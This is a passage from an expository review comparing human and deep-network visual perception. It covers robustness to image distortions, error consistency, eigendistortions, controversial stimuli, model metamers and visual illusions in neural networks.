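Adding noise to one band of frequencies, or suppressing a single cue such as texture, tests a specific idea about what a network uses. In less targeted experiments, researchers degrade whole photographs in measured steps, with noise, blur, lower contrast or stranger distortions, and compare how quickly people and networks stop recognising the objects. A group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, has run many of these comparisons since 2017. People were much more accurate than networks in the early ones, but the best networks now have higher average accuracy.

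Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three CNNs and small groups of people. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. One experiment added uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness, measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a random amount up to a set limit.

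| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise up to 0.1 | Noise limit at which accuracy is about 46% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

Without noise, VGG-16 was nine points more accurate than people, but at a noise limit of 0.1 it was 31 points less accurate. Lowering the contrast had a much smaller effect, and VGG-16 tolerated it about as well as people did.

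Each network's wrong answers also fell mostly into one category. When the noise limit was 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Anyone who had measured AlexNet at this noise level could therefore predict both that it would fail and which wrong answer it would give. But the favoured category differed between networks and distortions, so each combination needs its own measurement.

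### Training on one kind of noise

People may have done better because they have seen more degraded images, for example in fog or poor light. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials, and found that people were more robust than networks to every distortion except minor changes of colour. To test whether experience explained the difference, they then trained networks with the ResNet-50 design from scratch on distorted photographs.

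A network trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin, but the benefit hardly carried over to other distortions, and the training sometimes made performance on them worse. The most striking failure involved uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, and informal comparisons suggested that people cope with them about equally well. Yet a network trained on either type of noise was close to chance on the other.

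Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two further networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on the kinds of image they were trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the noisy images still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

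This is a serious problem for prediction. A psychometric function measured with salt-and-pepper noise would show that the first network was more robust than a person. We could use it to predict the network's performance at untested levels of the same noise, but not its failure on another noise that most people would consider nearly the same. A camera manufacturer could miss such a failure if it trained a network on simulated sensor noise and then tested it with the same simulation.

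Networks do sometimes transfer to new distortions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that carefully tuned training with two other kinds of noise, Gaussian and speckle, improved accuracy on many corruptions absent from training. They tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts at five strengths. However, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) found that several newer training methods lost much of their benefit on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, so the distance between training and test images may predict failure.

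### Web data and a new test

By 2021, networks had largely caught up with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of images, over 85,120 human trials. Twelve of the sets in this collection, called model-vs-human, use the earlier distortions, and the other five include sketches and silhouettes. Several people saw each image, so researchers can compare errors image by image.

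The best vision transformer and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, were both more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. The amount of training data had the largest effect, and even standard CNN designs improved greatly when trained on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about one million. People had only 200 milliseconds per image, so they might have done better with more time.

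Adversarial training had the opposite effect. The more strongly developers had trained a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial perturbations, the worse it performed on randomly distorted images, and rotating the image by 90 degrees halved its accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues measured wide noise channels in adversarially trained networks, which is consistent with this result.

The success of models trained on more data has two possible explanations. They may have learned to recognise objects in a way that survives distortion, or they may have practised on the test distortions, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data such as LAION, a huge collection of images and captions. They built a replacement from six deliberately artificial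 distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
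- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Li and colleagues checked in three ways whether LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. They compared model accuracy, which had levelled off near the top on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but was lower and much more varied on LAION-C. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

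The search is the most direct evidence against ImageNet-C, but it shows only that such pictures exist in LAION, not how common they are. Difficulty is weaker evidence, since an image can be hard just because little of the object is visible. The FID results would be easier to interpret next to the distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, since both test sets are altered versions of them. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist on the web, so some of the new distortions are probably rare in LAION rather than absent.

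The researchers tested 58 models and collected 11,400 responses from 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is a large vision transformer.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
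| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is a composite of the top scorers. The best models roughly matched these people on the first three distortions and were far better on the other three. The large gap between EVA-G and ResNet-50 suggests that newer models are more robust in general, rather than just better at the older tests, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from data, size or design.

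Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed on heavily covered images partly by using the visible background. At the highest distortion strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object. If the models rely on the background, their better-than-human accuracy could disappear when an object appears in an unusual place, such as a cow on a motorway. The experiment did not test this, but a simple follow-up could do so by separating objects from their usual backgrounds.

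Training greatly improved accuracy even on these distortions. After Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on photographs with the six distortions, its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. The images therefore contained the necessary information, as in the 2018 noise experiment.

A model's rank on ImageNet-C partly predicts its rank on LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders) of 0.66, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. This is useful for choosing between models, but some reversals are large. A ConvNeXt CNN and a BEiT vision transformer had almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 87.6% and 87.4%. ConvNeXt led by 50.4% to 11.8% on images with geometric shapes, but BEiT led by 43.8% to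 23.2% on images with stickers, even though both distortions cover parts of the image.

### Errors on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, the measure of shared errors, as an application of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share for two independent observers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

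expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 images right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which includes four images that both get wrong. If they are in fact both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, observed agreement is 0.80, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. κ doesn't depend on which wrong answers they give, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck.

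On the shape-texture cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, while κ between ResNet-50 and people was only 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, had a similar κ with people (0.066), but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711. The highest κ between any two networks was 0.793, for two CNNs with quite different designs tested on edge drawings.

Such similar errors make one network a poor check on another. If two networks are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both fail on 4% of images. With a κ of 0.793, both fail on about 17%. This overlap also complicates the case for wanting networks to fail as people do. Human-like errors may be easier to anticipate, but a person who checks a network's answers will miss more of its errors if both find the same images hard.

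In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks agree because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. They found that two networks with the same design but very different training images agreed less than two networks with different designs trained on the same images. This is better evidence than the *PsyPhy* experiment gave for a similar idea.

A model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how consistent its errors were with people's on five image sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, shape-texture conflicts and blurred photographs. On the other twelve sets, more accurate models' errors were no more consistent with people's.

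Part of this split probably follows from how κ is calculated. When accuracies differ, κ has an upper limit below 1. If people get 60% right and a network gets 90% right, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if people also fail on every image that the network gets wrong. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets where consistency improved, so a better model came closer to human accuracy and the limit on κ rose. On the other twelve, the best models had overtaken people, and further gains in accuracy lowered the limit. A low κ on those sets may therefore mean only that the model makes fewer mistakes than people do.

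On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found κ values of up to roughly 0.4 between models and people, and concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But each image had only one human response, so there is no κ between people for comparison. A value of 0.4 would be higher than the 0.331 between people on the shape-texture images.

### Too noisy for a ranking

Felix Wichmann's group in Tübingen, which helped to develop error consistency, has since examined how precisely researchers can measure it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) used bootstrapping. This method draws trials at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and calculates κ for the new sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval.

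In their simulations, the uncertainty in κ shrinks slowly as trials are added. With 400 trials, the interval is still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 data. Individual conditions in that study had only 160 to 640 images. Averaging over many conditions reduces the uncertainty, and the main conclusion still held that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

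The ranking had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the rankings from the resampled data, so most pairs of models kept their order. It is reliable enough to separate the top models from the bottom ones, but too uncertain to determine which of two similar models is more human-like. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. On its error-consistency test, one CLIP model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

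If two observers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's result on some images and answers independently on the rest, κ equals the share of results that were copied. In the example with two observers at 80%, copying on 37.5% of images gives an agreement of 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.68 = 0.80, as before. When the accuracies differ, κ still equals this share if the observer being copied is right exactly half the time. Otherwise, κ reflects both shared errors and the difference in accuracy.

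Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and never above 90%, because κ becomes unstable when errors are rare. Graded distortions are especially useful here because an experimenter can adjust their strength until people make enough mistakes to compare.

### Measuring distortion by human difficulty

Comparing different distortions requires a common scale. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.1 are in different units, and averaging over all strengths mixes images that everyone recognises with images that nobody does. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) propose measuring each distortion by how much harder it makes the task for people. This resembles the suggestion to match blur and shape distortion by human accuracy, but it covers many distortions at once.

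They used 65 conditions from model-vs-human, where a condition is one distortion at one strength. Four people had done each condition. Accuracies near 100% are squeezed together, so the researchers first converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln[a/(1 − a)]. They then calculated an effect size called Glass's Δ:

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

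On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If accuracy in a distorted condition is 75%, its logit is 1.10 and Δ is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −3.7. At 50% correct, Δ is −7.6. Dividing by the standard deviation on undistorted images puts every condition in the same units.

A statistical method that looks for bell-shaped clusters sorted the scores into four regimes:

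- reference, where images are about as easy as undistorted ones
- near-OOD, where accuracy falls moderately
- far-OOD, where recognition is much harder but still possible
- extreme-OOD, where people are at chance

People were no better than chance in 11 of the 65 conditions. Xu and colleagues excluded the extreme regime when they compared models, since shared errors mean little when everyone is guessing. The far regime is the least well defined because it contains few conditions spread over a wide range.

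The researchers compared 31 models with people on error consistency and on the chance-corrected rate at which a model and a person gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They averaged the two measures and divided by the value for pairs of people. A score of 1 would mean that a model resembles people as much as people resemble one another, but no model scored close to 1.

In the near regime, CNNs and vision-language models such as CLIP made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. In the far regime, the errors of vision transformers and vision-language models were about equally human-like, and more so than those of CNNs. A model's similarity to people under mild distortion therefore doesn't reliably predict its similarity under strong distortion.

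Differences in accuracy may again explain part of this reversal, because the scale equalises difficulty for people but not for networks. CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and strong noise, where these networks recognise very little. An observer close to chance cannot have a high κ with one who still recognises many objects. Low accuracy affects the agreement on wrong answers less, and CNNs scored poorly on that measure too. The comparison between model families is also somewhat unclear, because Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a CNN, among the vision transformers, and the vision-language models differed in training data as well as design.

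A scale based on human difficulty works well for testing whether networks fail as people do, but less well for predicting when a network will fail, because it doesn't reflect the network's training data. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise that are about equally hard for people would have similar scores, yet a network trained on one can outperform any person on that noise and still be close to chance on the other.

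## Test images computed from the networks themselves

Every experiment described so far began with a choice of what to vary, such as texture, a band of frequencies or the amount of noise. But a network may depend on some property that nobody has thought to vary. Researchers can avoid guessing by computing the test images from the network's own responses and asking people to judge them, though they then have to work out what the images reveal.

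### The most and least noticeable changes

A contrast threshold measures sensitivity to a pattern that the experimenter picked. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates which of all possible small changes to a photograph, called eigendistortions, alter a network's responses most and least. If the network's sensitivities match people's, people should notice the change that affects the network most when it is very faint, and the change that affects it least only when it is strong.

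The calculation uses Fisher information, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect a small change in the image from a set of noisy responses. Let f(x) be the list of the network's responses to an image x. If every response has the same amount of random noise, then:

J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

sensitivity to a change u = √(uᵀ J u)

Here ∂f/∂x is a table of how much each response changes when each pixel changes slightly, and u is a pattern of pixel changes with a total size of 1. The sensitivity therefore measures how far the responses move per unit of change in the image. The changes with the highest and lowest sensitivity are the eigenvectors of J with the largest and smallest eigenvalues λ. The lowest possible detection threshold for each is β/√λ, where β depends on the noise.

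Suppose a network has two input pixels, p₁ and p₂, and two responses, 2(p₁ + p₂) and p₁ − p₂. Brightening both pixels by 0.71, which is a change of size 1, moves the first response by 2.83 and leaves the second unchanged. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount moves only the second response, by 1.41. The eigenvalues are the squares of these numbers, 8 and 2, so the threshold should be twice as high for the second change as for the first.

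For a real photograph, J has a row and a column for every pixel, so it is too large to store. Berardino and colleagues instead started from a random pattern and repeatedly applied J to it, rescaling the result each time, until the pattern settled on the most noticeable change. A similar procedure gives the least noticeable change.

They then measured human thresholds for six photographs. On each trial, people saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and said which looked more distorted. A staircase set the strength of the distortion over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which people were right 75% of the time. A model's score was the average of ln(T_least / T_most), where T_least and T_most are the human thresholds for the distortions the model predicted would be least and most noticeable. A score of zero means people found the two distortions equally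 easy to see, and a higher score means a better match.

The researchers first tested six stages of the CNN VGG-16 on ten people. The early stages predicted human thresholds better than the later ones. At later stages, the changes predicted to be most noticeable became easier for people to see, but in general so did those predicted to be least noticeable. The deeper layers barely respond to some changes that people see easily.

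A second comparison, with nineteen participants, tested models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted images. A CNN with 436,908 adjustable parameters predicted the ratings of new images slightly better (a correlation of 0.86) than a model with only 12 parameters (0.82). The small model imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. It did much better than the CNN on the eigendistortion test. The CNN did somewhat worse than even the early stages of VGG-16, which had not been fitted to the ratings.

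The small model's advantage seems to come from local gain control, which divides each response by a measure of the brightness or contrast around it. A reduced version with only one stage of gain control had a correlation of just 0.74 with the ratings, but still beat the CNN and every stage of VGG-16 on eigendistortions. This is good evidence that testing on new images of the same kind can miss a serious failure to generalise, although the sample was only six photographs.

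The insensitivity of VGG-16's deep layers to visible changes is weaker evidence about object recognition. A person can see that a cat has moved slightly and still call it a cat, and a network that names objects should also give the same answer despite such changes. The insensitivity therefore doesn't show that the network will misname anything.

Each additional model adds two distortions to test on people. In *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) need only two per photograph, however many models they compare. They compute the pair of changes on which the models' relative sensitivities differ most. With this pair, they found that AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the detailed parts of a photograph, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth areas of constant colour. This difference held across 100 photographs and in newly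 trained copies of both networks, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before.

The detailed part of a photograph is often the object, so the researchers blurred either the object or the background and computed the distortions again. AlexNet's distortion fell on whichever part was still sharp, and ResNet-50's fell on the blurred part. The location of the distortions therefore depended on detail, not on whether a region belonged to the object. Training on stylised images barely changed the difference between the two designs. When the comparison included adversarially trained networks, the distortions separated the networks by training instead of by design. The study did not measure human thresholds for any of these distortions.

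### Images on which two networks disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) argues that ordinary photographs are poorly suited to comparing networks, since good networks mostly agree on them. For example, owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera and still score well on ordinary photographs.

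They therefore computed images that two networks classify differently with high confidence. Suppose network A should see a 7 and network B a 3. The score to maximise is:

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

Here p_A(7) is the probability network A gives that a 7 is present, and so on. If A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.10 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.20 to "7", the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so c is 0.80. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until c stops rising. The researchers required c to be at least 0.75. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, because the two networks can't both be right.

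People rated how likely it was that each digit or object was present, so they could report several or none. The researchers scored each model by how closely its probabilities correlated with these ratings.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models compared | 9 | 7 |
| People | 30 | 60, in two groups |
| Images per person | 720 controversial, 100 ordinary | 420 controversial, 60 ordinary |
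| Best predictor of people overall | ABS | JEM-20 |
| Next best | Pixel-similarity model | Two adversarially trained networks |
| Best on ordinary images alone | Ordinary classifiers did better than ABS | VGG-16 |

ABS ("analysis by synthesis") is a generative model, which learns what images of each category look like instead of only how to tell the categories apart. JEM-20 combines both kinds of learning. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may also have a generative component. Their results partly support this, but the pixel-similarity model is also generative and ranked last on photographs. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did.

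The comparison between JEM-20 and Wide-Resnet is more informative, because they have the same architecture and Wide-Resnet was much worse at predicting people's responses. However, unlike Wide-Resnet, JEM-20 also refines its internal representation in 20 steps before producing an output, so its advantage could come from this refinement as well as from its generative training. On the controversial images alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

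When Golan and colleagues generated images that two ordinary classifiers would label differently, the results usually looked meaningless to people. Such an image shows that both networks are wrong, but reveals little about where either network's boundary between a 3 and a 7 lies. Ordinary classifiers are trained to tell digits from one another, but not from things that aren't digits. That can't fully explain the errors, though, because a network also trained on a variety of non-digit images still detected digits in such patterns.

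Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. People classified these images consistently, but adversarially trained networks agreed with them only about as often as expected by chance. The search needs a network's output probabilities but not its weights, which eigendistortions normally require, so researchers could also use it on commercial models that provide these probabilities.

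### Images that a network treats as equivalent

In colour vision, metamers are lights that contain different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical, because they have the same effect on the three types of colour receptor in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, computed the equivalent for networks. They recorded a network's activity a at one stage for a photograph, then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise:

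‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖

Here a′ is the activity that the adjusted image produces at the same stage. Later stages receive the image only through this one, so their activity and the network's final answer match as well. The researchers kept an image only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than two random photographs' activities match each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph.

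A metamer can differ from its photograph in ways that are obvious to people but make almost no difference to the network, which is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation.

Groups of about 20 people sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets, people recognised fewer metamers when the researchers had matched a later stage. At the last stages, people's accuracy was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as accurately as the original photographs. Metamers of two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people tried to identify which of 793 words they were hearing.

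The late stages of these networks therefore discard much of what people need to recognise an object. We can't tell from a metamer which cue the network uses instead. The metamer and the photograph must share whatever produces the activity, but in the metamer it is mixed with noise that the network ignores.

Feather and colleagues ruled out category labels and texture bias as the cause, because networks that learned without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers at the last stages, and training on stylised images didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't help. Robustness to attacks doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version smooths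 the signal before shrinking it, which prevents false patterns.

Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. The error-consistency experiments found that CNNs can make very similar errors on distorted photographs, but those CNNs may still ignore quite different things.

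In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by matching an image to several networks in turn, which should remove anything that only one network ignores. Other networks could recognise late-stage metamers from a group of four CNNs, but were much worse at recognising those from a group of vision transformers. The researchers used about 25 other networks as judges instead of people. This may be unreliable, because those networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained transformers poorly even though the images looked natural. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* extends the method from images and sound to networks that process graphs.

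Researchers can't compute metamers for a person, because they can't read out the brain's activity in enough detail. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) searches for them by trial and error. It uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to choose the directions in which to change a photograph, and the person's answers to determine how far each change can go before it becomes noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at early stages, the reverse of the eigendistortion result for VGG-16. But the two results don't necessarily conflict, because *MAME* used a different network and changed the texture statistics of whole images.

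### Do artificial images matter?

An obvious objection to these methods is that no camera will produce a metamer by accident, so a network could follow a sensible rule on photographs and behave strangely only on images it will never receive. Some results support this. The models that best predicted people's responses across all the images, most of which were controversial, were not the best on ordinary images. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it performed on out-of-distribution images, such as blurred or noisy ones (−0.16 on ImageNet-C and −0.17 on the 2021 Tübingen collection).

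Golan and colleagues reply that a severe test must go beyond the training data. They are right, as the star-and-moon network showed, but this only justifies using unusual images to show that two rules differ. Whether the difference matters depends on the images the network will be given in use.

The objection is weaker against eigendistortions, which are small changes to real photographs. It doesn't apply when someone has a reason to make the images on purpose, for example to get past a face-recognition system. For accidental failures, I think these methods are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting what will go wrong.

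The computed distortions pointed to a difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had set out to test, in how sensitive they are to changes in smooth and detailed areas. A follow-up could add ordinary camera noise only to smooth areas, such as sky or a painted wall, or only to detailed ones, and measure a psychometric function for each network. If noise in the smooth areas reduced ResNet-50's accuracy relatively more than AlexNet's, a sensitivity found with artificial images would have predicted a failure on realistic ones.

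## Visual illusions in networks trained on images and video

A visual illusion is a systematic error in which nearly everyone misjudges a length, a brightness or a movement in the same direction. The illusion persists even when people know the truth. Unlike random errors, which mostly reflect noise in the observer, systematic errors can show what the observer assumes about its input.

In Adelson's checker-shadow illusion, two squares on a chequerboard send the same amount of light to the eye, but the one in shadow looks lighter. The standard explanation is that the visual system allows for the shadow, since a square that reflects as much light in dimmer illumination must have a paler surface. On a real chequerboard this gives the right answer about the surface, and it is wrong only as a judgement of how much light reaches the eye.

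The direction of an error can also distinguish between rules. Suppose a program removes noise from photographs by replacing each pixel's brightness with 80% of its own value plus 20% of its neighbours' average. This works because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. A grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.58 among bright neighbours (0.9) and 0.42 among dark ones (0.1). A program that sharpens blurred photographs might instead take 120% of the pixel's value and subtract 20% of its neighbours' average, which gives 0.42 among the bright neighbours and 0.58 among the dark ones. The first program's error is towards the surroundings, which psychologists call assimilation, and the second's is away from them, which they call contrast. People show both, depending on the pattern.

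### Getting an answer from a network

A person can say which of two lines looks longer, but an image classifier can't, because it has no output for length. *MindSet: Vision* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides test images for 30 findings from the psychology of vision and code for three kinds of readout.

The simplest test is classification, in which a network names objects drawn in an unfamiliar style, such as dotted outlines. Another test compares the network's internal responses to different images. People see a circle partly hidden by a square as a whole circle. If a network does too, its response to a whole circle should be more similar to its response to the partly hidden circle than to its response to a circle with a piece cut out.

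Neither method works well for judgements about one part of an image, such as the line in the Müller-Lyer illusion. That line looks longer with outward-pointing fins at its ends and shorter with inward-pointing ones. The fins are the inducing elements, the parts of the figure that cause the illusion. For such cases, the toolbox trains a decoder:

1. Freeze the network and attach a small linear readout to one of its layers.
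2. Train the readout to estimate the line's length in images where the fins lie scattered around, detached from the line.
3. Attach the fins and ask for the length again.
4. Check whether the readout overestimates lines with outward fins and underestimates lines with inward fins, and whether sharper fins increase the error.

The weakness is that neither the network nor the readout was trained on lines with fins attached. Suppose the readout estimates a 100-pixel line at 70 pixels with outward fins and 60 with inward fins. The difference is in the same direction as in humans, but it means little because both estimates are so poor. A readout that partly measured the figure's total width would also report longer lines with outward fins, because those fins extend past the ends of the line. Adding plain crossbars to the ends of some lines would show how much of the error comes from attaching anything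 at all.

Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the findings. Most of the decoders did not generalise from the scattered images to the illusions, and some estimates were about ten times the true size. Most networks did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion. Results were mixed for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. A ResNeXt-101, one of the networks with more reasonable estimates, showed the reverse effect.

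In the Jastrow illusion, the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. Biscione and colleagues' main results show this effect in most of the networks, but their layer-by-layer results show no systematic effect in any of them. The main results include only the layer with the largest effect in each network. With many layers to choose from, and enough images to make tiny differences statistically significant, at least one layer will nearly always show some effect. Biscione and colleagues themselves call this selection method uninformative.

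The absence of the Müller-Lyer illusion is also uncertain, because one vision transformer showed the human pattern in its middle layers and earlier studies reported the illusion in VGG-19 and ResNet-101. The decoders are so unreliable that we can't tell whether a network lacks an illusion or the decoder failed to detect it.

### Brightness and colour in restored images

Networks that produce images need no separate readout, because the experimenter can measure the illusion in the output. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained small CNNs, each with one hidden layer of eight filters, to remove noise, remove blur or correct the colour of the lighting. They then gave the networks illusions in which identical targets look different because of their surroundings, and checked whether the targets still matched in the output.

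The table shows the results for grey images. In the Chevreul illusion, flat bands of increasing brightness seem to have lighter and darker edges.

| Illusion | Noise removal | Colour correction | Blur removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dungeon (squares within a grid) | As in people | Reversed | Reversed |
| Hong-Shevell (rings) | As in people | As in people | As in people |
| White (grey bars on stripes) | As in people, but weak | As in people | As in people |
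| Luminance gradient (discs on a gradient) | As in people, but weak | As in people | As in people |
| Chevreul (flat bands) | Absent | Absent | As in people |

The effects can be large. A follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), reports that one shallow network changed the red values of two targets in the Dungeon illusion from 0.58 each to 0.77 and 0.24.

But the effects also depended on details that shouldn't matter if the networks worked as people do. In people, these illusions usually get stronger as the pattern gets finer. The noise-removal network's Dungeon effect weakened when the researchers enlarged the pattern, and in grey images it disappeared when the targets were eight pixels wide instead of four. But it also weakened when they made the pattern finer. In a version with larger filters, shrinking the targets from four pixels to three turned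 assimilation into contrast. Several common changes to a deeper network's design, such as pooling, removed or reversed the effect in grey images.

### Motion in a still picture

The Rotating Snakes illusion is a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested it on PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer predicts its own input and passes on only the error, as the brain does in some theories. The training data were about five hours of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World.

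The researchers gave the trained network the same still picture 20 times in a row and had it predict the next frames. They then measured optical flow, the displacement of points from one predicted frame to the next. A network that treats the picture as still should predict no displacement.

After training on about 400,000 frames, PredNet predicted rotation in the direction that people see. In a picture with four rings, the average displacement was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 in a control picture where people see no motion. PredNet predicted rotation in all four rings at once, whereas people do not see rotation in a ring they are attending to.

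The result has proved fragile. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it, but when they trained ten networks of the same design on the same video, the networks varied widely in whether they showed the illusion. Watanabe's group also reported, in the notes to *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, that a bug had made the original training video show the same two frames in a row. They released a model trained on a corrected version.

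### After the motion stops

After watching movement in one direction for a while, people see stationary objects as shifted the opposite way. This motion aftereffect is useful for testing because it changes an image's apparent position without changing the image. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues at York University in Canada used it to compare people, monkeys and networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (*Current Biology*, 2026).

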